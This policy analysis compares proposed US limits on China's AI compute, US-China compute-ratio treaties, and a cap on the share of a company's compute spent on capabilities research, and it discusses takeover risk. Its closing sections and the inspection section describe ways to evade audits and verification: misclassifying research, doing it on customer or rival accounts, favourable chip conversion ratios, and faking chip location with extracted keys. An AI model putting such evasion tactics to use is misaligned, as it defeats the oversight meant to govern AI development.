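If the Chinese government wanted American chips, it would have reason to exaggerate its best chip and hide its total stock. Reporting a faster chip made in larger numbers would raise the limit on imported chips, and reporting a smaller total would leave more room under the 5% line. The demand test makes exaggeration harder because a single prototype would not satisfy it. AI Frontiers recommends counting only chips made in commercial quantities for the same reason.

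Actual Chinese production helps pass the demand test but uses up room under the limit of 5% of America's compute stock. If demand were 2 million chips, passing the test would take 500,000 910Cs, equivalent to about 375,000 H100s. That one year of output would use half of what the 5% limit now allows.

Neither peg stops China from making its own chips. The United States can refuse to sell chips to China, but Chinese factories can keep producing them after China passes 5%. Domestic production is then the main legal way for China to add compute, so the bill encourages China to make chips rather than buy them.

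This conflicts with another of the bill's aims, to keep China dependent on American hardware by "crowding out" its chipmakers. American companies can't crowd them out while the 5% line blocks their sales. If sales resumed and took enough customers from Huawei, its output might fall below 25% of demand, and the United States would then have to deny every licence, which would send those customers back to Huawei.

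### The case for 8 or 9 to 1

AI Frontiers proposes a looser limit on total compute. It takes as given that the Trump administration wants to export chips, and aims to allow this without losing America's main advantage. It would aim for an American lead of about 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below its estimate of the current lead. This would permit significant sales and keep some Chinese developers using American chips, without helping China as much as the 50% rule might. Exported chips would match China's latest widely available chips in quality, without the extra 10% in the SCALE Act.

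The target is so close to the present ratio that measurement error could decide whether any exports are allowed. If the United States has 14.4 million H100 equivalents, an 8-to-1 ratio allows China 1.8 million. If the true lead is 12 to 1, China has 1.2 million and could import 600,000. If it is 9 to 1, China has 1.6 million and could import 200,000. By Epoch AI's count, China is already 200,000 over the limit.

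AI Frontiers acknowledges the problem and adds that an annual estimate, like the one Moolenaar wants, would make it worse. An error in the estimate would affect a whole year's orders, and the chips would last for years after anyone corrected it. For example, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that it had imported before tighter controls took effect in 2023. AI Frontiers recommends that policymakers choose a higher ratio if they mainly fear helping China too much, and a lower one if they mainly fear losing harmless sales.

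Growth in American compute is a bigger difficulty. If the American stock tripled in a year, an 8-to-1 ratio would allow China 5.4 million H100 equivalents, 3.4 million more than Epoch AI's figures give it now. AI Frontiers considers the 50% rule too generous, but a ratio tied to all American compute would soon allow far more than the 890,000 chips CNAS expected under that rule. AI Frontiers recommends tightening the rules over time, but the ratio would probably have to rise quickly to hold down China's allowance.

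### The case for the largest possible lead

A fixed ratio lets China's capability keep rising. In the example, its 5.4 million H100 equivalents would be about six times what OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. If a dangerous military or cyber capability needs a certain amount of compute, China could reach that amount while staying at one eighth of the American total.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wants the United States to stop exporting AI chips to China altogether. He argues that no policy can allow sales, be enforceable and protect national security at the same time (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). A ban would spare officials from estimating China's total compute before deciding on each licence, though they would still have to stop smuggling.

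Supporters of a large lead also cite Chinese researchers. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of a shortage of compute. This is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies, though a scientist who wants more chips has some reason to stress the shortage.

### The case for selling

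Nvidia and the White House have fought several of the bills, which would cost Nvidia billions in sales. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was strategically better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which gives Washington leverage, than to push China into building its own. On this view, strict controls cost American companies revenue and helped Huawei and its competitor Cambricon gain market share. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) likewise urges Congress to leave chip restrictions out of the defence bill for the sake of the American chip industry.

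The argument depends on Chinese companies building less if they can buy more, but Chinese officials and industry leaders have given little sign of this. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Beijing has reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones, and it held back most of the H200s that Washington approved. American sales may still slow Huawei somewhat, but Beijing can limit that effect by restricting imports.

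The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would order the administration to determine whether access to American chips would make China reduce its own efforts.

### Dominance or restraint

All these proposals would limit China's compute but not America's. The SCALE Act's declared policy is to stop any adversary from approaching "parity" with the United States, which would give up nothing in return. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, the United States scrapped ships to get its ratio with Japan. Moolenaar's proposed 10% limit is closer to the naval margin over Germany that Churchill announced for Britain in 1912, although Churchill also offered to match German cuts.

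China therefore has no reason to help the limit work. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the defence bill's chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A one-sided ratio also does not reduce the risk from the most powerful systems if American companies build them.

An advantage of a unilateral limit is that the United States can adopt it now, without China's consent or inspectors in Chinese data centres. A larger lead could also make the leader more careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it for that purpose, and neither Moolenaar's letter nor the SCALE Act would require American developers to do so.

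### What Congress is close to passing

The SCALE Act had no cosponsors by June 2026, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), and was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* (2026).

Congress has instead put its effort into the AI Overwatch Act, which relies on fixed classes of chip. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version in April. The Senate text sorts data-centre chips into two main classes:

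- Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the H200, need a licence, and the Commerce Department must notify Congress at least 30 days before approving one.
- Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's Blackwells, may not go to China at all. The same ban covers any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

The AI Overwatch Act's rule for new chips is meant to stop companies from designing products just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Oddly, Nvidia could apply to sell the H200, which is better than anything Huawei makes, but not a new chip with half the processing power of Huawei's 910C. Under the SCALE Act, the new chip would be easier to approve than the H200. If China produced an equivalent to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the SCALE Act's chip limit would allow Blackwell sales, but the AI Overwatch Act would still ban them.

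The Senate text also contains a relative test. Before approving a licence, officials would have to certify that the sale would not harm America's advantage over the buyer's country in total installed processing power. The test sets no numerical threshold, and almost any sale to China narrows the ratio a little, so a strict official could refuse everything and a lenient one could ignore small changes. Senator Jim Banks secured a version of the bill in the Senate's annual defence bill in July, but the test may have been dropped, since his office's summary in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) doesn't mention it. Negotiators had also cut the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report that his office republished as *Tech* (2026).

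Sponsors favour the defence bill because Congress passes one every year, but a provision in an early draft can still be removed. In 2025 the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority for chips, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

Support had grown by late 2026. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a "developing consensus" on limiting China's access to chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. The three are the AI Overwatch Act; the Chip Security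 Act, which would require companies to track exported chips; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the package, and its leaders had not released the final text. If the package became law at the end of the year, the Blackwell ban would last until about the middle of 2028. No statute would limit China's total compute, and BIS could still change its rule setting the 50% share for older chips.

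## A compute ratio agreed between the United States and China

A negotiated compute ratio would restrain both the United States and China, unlike the limits before Congress, which would restrain only China. No such agreement exists, and neither government has publicly proposed one. Negotiators would first have to agree on how much compute each country has now, and published estimates of the American lead range from 5:1 to 14:1.

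### How large is the American lead?

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of known AI supercomputers and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. Epoch AI's customs data give a ratio of about 7 to 1.

The US lead is much larger when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned about 5%, so the five US companies had about 14 times as much.

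A lead of 10 to 1 is a reasonable middle estimate. But if the treaty based the ratio on the compute each country already had, China would gain from a high count of its chips during the negotiations and a low count once the ratio was in force.

Huawei's output is one of the largest unknowns. The US Commerce Department projected that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 (equivalent to 150,000 H100s), while some outside estimates reached about 800,000 (600,000 H100s). Part of the gap may come from parts Huawei obtained from TSMC through Sophgo, which a count of Chinese factory output would miss. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Uncertainty about new production should therefore matter less over time, but uncertainty about the chips China already has will remain.

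Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that smugglers have brought the equivalent of 290,000 H100s into China. Trade records suggest that some chips may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $30,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips.

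Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are harder to assign to a country. If the cluster is in Malaysia and belongs to an American cloud provider, a count by location assigns it to Malaysia, a count by owner to the United States, and a count by user, like the one in the SCALE Act, to China. Only the count by user measures how much compute the Chinese company can use. Inspectors can see where a chip is, but they would have to read the provider's customer records to learn who uses it.

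### What a miscount would permit

Suppose a treaty sets the ratio at exactly 10 to 1, so that each country's limit depends on the other's stock. The United States has 14.4 million H100 equivalents, as in the earlier example, and both governments accept that figure. China declares 1.2 million but has 1.65 million. The undeclared 450,000 is the difference between the low and high estimates of Huawei's one-year output.

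| | China's stock (million) | China's limit (million) | America's stock (million) | America's limit (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 1.20 | 1.44 | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| In fact | 1.65 | 1.44 | 14.4 | 16.5 |

The declared figure would let China add 240,000 chips, although it is actually 210,000 over its limit. If it adds them, the true ratio falls to 7.6 to 1. The declared figure also puts the United States 2.4 million chips over its limit, when the true figure would let it add 2.1 million.

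Under a 10 to 1 ratio, the 450,000 hidden Chinese chips change the American limit by 4.5 million. If the United States hid 450,000 chips, China's limit would change by only 45,000. Inspectors therefore have to count the smaller stock ten times as precisely as the larger one, even though outsiders know less about it.

A treaty could allow for such errors. If inspectors can count China's stock only to within 20%, they could measure a true ratio of 10 to 1 as anything between 8.3 and 12.5 to 1. But permitting any ratio in that range would create the loose mutual caps described earlier, under which both countries can keep building unless the treaty also fixes their totals.

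### Which inspections can establish a total

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A government can use satellites, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without the other country's permission. It needs permission to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Using chips that report their location or activity requires an agreement about the hardware.

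*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) separates locating a country's compute from checking that known compute isn't being used for a large training run. A ratio depends on the first task. Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They might eventually be able to verify the location of newer chips by measuring how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its response.

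Checking for a forbidden training run takes more work. A data centre would keep a register of its chips' activities, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared jobs in a facility both countries trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Another option is to restrict data flow between groups of chips, with perhaps 128 chips in each, so that each group can serve users but the groups cannot efficiently train a model together.

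Inspectors enforcing a ratio would not need to know what a chip is being used for, because it would count the same for any use. They would therefore learn fewer commercial and military secrets than inspectors enforcing a cap on training, which might make a ratio easier to accept. But they would need to count the chips at every site, while inspectors enforcing a training cap can leave out some sites that are too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart warn, however, that developers could link such sites together.

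Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. To hide 450,000 chips in facilities below that size, a government would need at least 45 buildings, which would be hard but not impossible to keep secret. Public sources give locations for only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner and attribute another 1.12 million to China without identifying the company.

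New chips are easier to track. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would need to search for it only when the treaty began. If legal stocks kept tripling each year, 450,000 hidden chips would soon make little difference to the ratio. But under a ratio with a ceiling, those chips would matter until they wore out or became obsolete.

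### What Plan A does with compute

*AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed published plan for a deal. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario described in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its compute, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that the other side can audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of all existing chips.

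If China hid only 1.5% of its stock, a measured ratio of 10 to 1 would really be 9.85 to 1, an error small enough for almost any treaty. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

The main limit in Plan A is on capability, and it is equal. Both countries raise a common ceiling at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI reaches about the level of top human geniuses. Compute keeps growing under joint supervision, and the American lead shrinks. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, gives the shares and estimates that total compute grows about 10,000-fold by 2040. If the world has 100 units before the deal, the figures work out as follows:

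| | Before the deal | 2040 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 350,000 | 4,375-fold |
| China | 8 | 200,000 | 25,000-fold |
| Everyone else | 12 | 450,000 | 37,500-fold |
| US lead over China | 10 to 1 | 1.75 to 1 | |

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the plan's four principles is to deliberately let several companies in several countries reach comparable capability, so that no project builds an overwhelming lead.

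America's 10 to 1 lead remains only in the compute that each country keeps in "cold storage", which matches what it had before the deal. Each can destroy the rest of the other's compute. America's new data centres are in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China's are in Canada. Their chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending permission. If one country breaks the deal, each is supposed to destroy the other's data centres, which would leave only the reserves and restore America's lead.

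Forethought doubts that China would carry this out, because its compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. That prospect should also worry China before it signs, since the United States would be in a better relative position if the deal collapsed.

If neither country carried out the threat, both would resume the race with far more compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway burst of AI-driven research about five times faster. By 2040, such a burst would be about 600 times faster than without the deal. Forethought therefore leans towards freezing hardware at first and letting algorithms improve slowly, because governments can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy them. A ratio with a ceiling would fit that approach better than Plan A.

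In a discussion of the scenario, one contributor proposed a similar variant that would heavily restrict the supply of compute while algorithmic research continued. The contributor thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The MIRI draft agreement also sets equal limits, through a fixed cap on training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up America's technological lead. None of these plans sets a ratio for the compute that the two countries actually use.

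A ratio would at least give the two countries a rule to apply. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes how each country could cripple the other's data centres but not how they would settle disputes before doing so. In one episode, regulators disagree about whether an AI that learns on the job is too dangerous, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. An author of the scenario replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better proposals.

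### Unequal ceilings in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both unequal and equal ceilings on nuclear weapons. Their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in May 1972 that froze missile launchers for five years at about these numbers:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
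| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Each country could replace some old land-based launchers with new ones on submarines. The agreement froze land-based launchers at whatever number each country had built or begun, without specifying the totals. The Americans relied on their own satellites to count Soviet silos.

President Nixon could accept the Soviet Union having 38% more launchers because the agreement left out the weapons in which America led. The United States had more than 400 long-range bombers, compared with about 150 Soviet ones, and had begun to fit its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

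Many senators still disliked the smaller number. Senator Henry Jackson amended the resolution approving the agreement to ask the president to seek a future treaty that did not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. At Vladivostok in 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 built on those equal totals, but the Senate never approved it.

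Meanwhile the number of warheads grew quickly. During the 1970s the United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles. Those 1,046 launchers could deliver about 6,600 warheads without breaking the launcher limit. The Soviet Union followed, and its larger missiles could carry more. SALT II limited new land-based missiles to ten warheads each, but by then both countries had thousands more warheads than in 1972.

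The negotiators had limited what they could verify, because satellites could count silos but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. Later treaties went further. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, but it still counted a bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Negotiators of a compute treaty face a similar temptation to limit what is easy to verify, because counting chips is easier than measuring the capability developers get from them.

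### What the ratio would leave out

Better algorithms could change the balance without any new chips, just as extra warheads did without any new launchers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months. If all of that lead came from algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a 10 to 1 American lead in chips would be multiplied by 3.3, making it equivalent to 33 to 1. If both countries had to publish their algorithms, as Plan A requires, the lead would fall back to 10 to 1.

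How each country divides its compute also matters. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that capability depends on the compute in a single project, and gives a scenario in which China puts two thirds of its stock into one national effort. If the United States had 100 units of compute and China had 10, that project would have 6.7 units. An American company with a tenth of its country's compute would have 10, so the leading projects would be much closer in compute than the countries.

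Negotiators would also have to decide how to count other countries' compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. By Epoch AI's customs count, countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the compute. If China insisted on treating them all as American allies, an American lead of 7 to 1 would become 9 to 1.

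In 1972 the Soviet Union declared that it would have the right to a matching increase if America's NATO allies built more missile submarines than they already had or were building. The United States rejected the claim. Other countries' forces would matter far more in Plan A, where countries besides the United States and China hold 45% of the world's compute by 2040. Together with the United States they would have four times as much compute as China, and together with China they would have almost twice as much as the United States.

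Forethought also raises a problem with enforcement. If Europe became a third AI power, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of China's forces but not America's. The United States would then depend on China, its main rival, to stop a European breach.

### Would China accept a smaller share?

The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because it is losing the AI race. In the scenario, the United States has a large lead in both capability and compute by 2029, and its compute lead widens its capability lead. Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as an "enforced tie" in China's favour. This reasoning supports Plan A's terms, under which China catches up, better than it supports a permanent 10 to 1 ratio.

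China might still prefer a guaranteed tenth to what it could get alone, particularly if Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's. But a treaty that only capped China's share wouldn't guarantee it anything. China would probably want a right to buy chips up to its limit, which would require Washington to give up control over exports.

Chinese leaders may also expect to do better by waiting. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag of one or two years in its models while it spends about ten years catching up on chip production. A fixed ratio would make China's disadvantage permanent, when under this strategy it would be temporary. The critic of Plan A quoted earlier lists industries in which China already leads, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots, and doubts that such a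 confident country would think it needed an invasive deal to survive.

China's aims could make it more willing to limit training than to limit total compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to build AGI (Chan's testimony). A country with those aims could give up some very large training runs, but it would need many chips to run finished models, and a ratio would limit those chips too.

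Chinese official statements offer little support for an unequal limit. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, states that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". China took a similar position on nuclear weapons. When the Trump administration pressed it to join arms talks in 2020, the Foreign Ministry's arms-control chief, Fu Cong, said China would gladly take part if the United States, which then had well over ten times as many warheads, came down to China's level.

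Status would make agreement harder. It was also an issue when Japan objected to being limited to 60% of the American fleet, and China would be accepting a limit of 10%. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai already sees US chip policy as an effort to preserve American dominance and stop China from catching up. That isn't an official position, but a treaty with the same effect would be open to the same complaint.

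### Would the United States accept parity?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the terms most attractive to China are those the United States is least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to China like "technologically enforced containment". Friedman thinks neither a shared fear of dangerous AI nor inspections would settle who should hold the lead.

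Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues against parity. It warns that AI could let authoritarian governments repress people on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power, and concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, above all in compute. Forethought shares part of this concern, because under Plan A China would nearly catch up in chips and have access to every published algorithm. If the deal then failed, China might win the race and its leader might rule the world. Davidson still thinks Plan A reduces the danger of an AI takeover by more than it increases the danger from China, but would prefer a version that stays closer to the present balance.

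The argument for accepting parity depends on how dangerous the technology is. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the United States gains nothing by building it first, and its lead is worth giving up for an agreement that stops both countries from building it. If American developers can control it, the lead is very valuable. People who expect neither outcome soon have little reason to make major concessions for any deal.

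The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading American AI companies, since the deal would take away power they would otherwise gain. A treaty would also need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Senators who wanted equality with the Soviet Union in 1972 were trying to avoid inferiority, whereas this deal would require the United States to give up a tenfold lead. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" to two of the most common objections, "America would never do it" and "China would never do it."

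One of Plan A's authors replied to the critic that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would lose interest, and the United States might become more interested. The best time to negotiate a ratio may therefore be when both governments think they could lose the race, but they would then be unlikely to agree on 10 to 1.

The reported results of the US-China summits in September and November 2026 include no limit on either country's compute. According to Axios, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after the September summit. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott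 Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

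## Capping capabilities research as a share of a company's own compute

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed that leading AI developers publish how they divide their compute and then cut the share that goes to capabilities R&D, the research and training meant to make AI systems more capable. The limit is a share of the company's own compute, and a company can adopt it without a treaty or a count of anyone else's chips. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

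### From a log of every job to a published share

Under the proposal, a company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log would also include the owner, the code and data, and any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. For a job that serves a customer, it would include the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the result. The company would also keep the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to retain any data.

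The company would then convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen count any job that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. That includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training runs, and the AI agents that help with any of these. They admit they can't define the boundary precisely, but think its exact position matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains through work that falls outside the definition.

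Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the resulting shares, an estimate of the error and the conversion ratios between chips. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, picked at random and weighted by compute. An outside auditor would check all this. Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving it to financial reports or another channel where a false statement brings real liability.

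The company would then cut the capabilities share. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with two disclosures:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
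| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that the company trains on counts towards capabilities, so the full capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. About 70% of the freed compute goes to customers.

Capabilities research may not be the best place to get compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who limits both the service that customers lose and the delay to any new capability. In the baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers that chance by less than one additional percentage point. But because Gan's regulator cannot accept a long delay, the model is little help in estimating the benefit of one.

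### What 15% does to research compute

Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% divides research compute by about 4.3. Suppose the company starts with 100 units of compute and triples its stock each year:

| Years after the cap | Total compute | Research at 64% | Research at 15% | Research if the 15% share falls by two thirds each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 300 | 192 | 45 | 15 |
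| 2 | 900 | 576 | 135 | 15 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,728 | 405 | 15 |

With a constant 15% share, research compute passes its old level of 64 units after about 1.3 years and keeps tripling every year, as it would have without the cap. On any given date, the company has the research compute it would otherwise have had about 1.3 years earlier. To hold research compute at 15 units, the company would have to reduce the share to 5% after one year and 1.7% after two.

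The lag would be 2.1 years if the company's compute stock doubled annually and about one year if it quadrupled. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower growth. In its extrapolation, each tenfold increase in a lab's stock adds a year to the time needed to build more. Epoch AI adds that labs could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting more of their stock to training. A cap on the research share would limit this shift, although a company could still cut experiments to make room for a bigger training run.

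*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. In a model like this, a one-off cut in compute delays progress, but a lasting slowdown requires compute to grow more slowly.

### From less compute to more time

Dividing research compute by 4.3 does not necessarily make research 4.3 times slower. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

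software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If the amount of labour stays the same, the cut makes software progress 1.9 times slower. But labour includes AI agents, and Dean and Larsen count the compute that runs them as capabilities R&D. If AI agents did all the labour and the cap reduced their work by the same factor, progress would be 4.3 times slower. The cap would therefore slow research more as companies automated more of it.

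Tadepalli also thinks recent evidence favours limits on research compute. The evaluator METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have increased its research compute to keep its faster researchers supplied, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this increase is taken into account.

The AI Futures Project tests policies like the cap in its AI Futures Model. Research compute in the model is used to run experiments and automated researchers and to train new models, and each software improvement makes the next one harder to find. The forecasts depend on when AI fully automates coding and how much research speeds up afterwards. In August 2026, the project's staff gave median estimates for full coding automation that ranged from 2027 to 2030.

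The equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* are simple enough to check the estimate by hand. There Gan assumes:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research share × total compute)^0.5

Total compute doubles every six months. Research productivity rises tenfold between the AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. With no limits, that transition takes 18 months. Gan's baseline research share is 50%. Starting from 64% instead, and keeping the 18 months, the equations give these results for different limits:

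| Limit on research compute | Whole transition (months) | Second half of the capability gain (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2.9 |
| 15% of a growing stock | 27 | 3.6 |
| Fixed at the starting amount, with no cut | 32 | 7.6 |
| 15%, with the share halving each year | 37 | 5.9 |
| Fixed at 15% of the starting stock | 65 | 15.7 |

The 15% cap adds a delay of nine months, close to Dean and Larsen's figure of one year. Research compute lags by more than that, about 12.6 months at Gan's growth rate, but the delay is shorter because the company keeps the progress it made before the cap.

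A company that stopped adding research compute would slow down more than one that cut research to 15% of its compute and kept expanding. Its research would still speed up as better models made it more productive, but growth in research compute, the other cause of acceleration, would be gone.

The last column shows another weakness of a constant share. More than eight of the nine extra months come in the first half of the capability gain, and the more dangerous second half lasts only about three weeks longer than with no limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *How to pace the US frontier*. They would rather have the extra time late in the transition, when hurrying is riskier and more capable AIs can help with safety research.

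As under Plan A, a company could still use its chips for a sudden burst of research. If it lifted its cap, it could return to a 64% share almost at once, which would multiply its research compute by 4.3.

Dean and Larsen consider a year's delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed halt. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

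Capping compute at a fixed amount would avoid some of these problems. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. The tax is meant for risks that grow gradually with capability, and the hard cap for risks that could appear suddenly. A company could not raise its hard cap by buying more chips, but somebody would have to choose the number and lower it as algorithms improved, as with a FLOP threshold.

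### Meeting the percentage without slowing down

A company under a 15% cap must add about 6.7 chips for each extra one it wants to use for research. To get back to 64 units of research compute, the company in the example would need 427 units in total. That is expensive, but the other 85% of the chips can earn money from customers. If too few customers will pay full price, the company can sell its services at a loss, since every 85 units that customers use permit another 15 units of research. Selling at a loss would benefit customers, but it would also make the cap less effective at slowing research.

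Old hardware can also inflate the total. Dean and Larsen include idle compute in their example disclosures, so a company might keep old chips on its books to enlarge its research allowance. Regulators could prevent this by leaving idle chips out of the total.

A company can also understate its research share by choosing a favorable conversion ratio between chips. Suppose it has 90 old chips and 10 new ones, and uses only the new ones for research. If each new chip is worth three old ones for research but the company counts it as 1.5, it reports a research share of 15 out of 105 units, or 14.3%. The true share is 30 out of 120, or 25%. Publishing the ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend, would at least let outsiders challenge them.

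Lifland identifies two basic ways to cheat an auditor: misreport what visible compute is doing, or do the forbidden work on compute the auditor can't see. For example, a company could use a customer account to have its own publicly released AI system do research, then bring the results back inside. It could also have a rival's public model do the research. Neither job would appear in the company's records as capabilities R&D.

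Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and misclassified research because both can happen without an outright lie. For example, a manager with a deadline may sincerely decide that a useful experiment is mainly about safety. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure state that the company is neither using outside compute nor misclassifying research.

Customer traffic creates a similar temptation, because a company can train its next model on the conversations and code that its current model produces for customers. The compute that serves customers then also produces training data. If the company in the example did this with all its customer traffic after the cut, its true capabilities share would be 71%, not 20%. Dean and Larsen count any output that the company trains on, even if the company paraphrases it first. Traffic is harder to check when the company has promised not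 to retain the customer's data, because the auditor has no transcripts to read.

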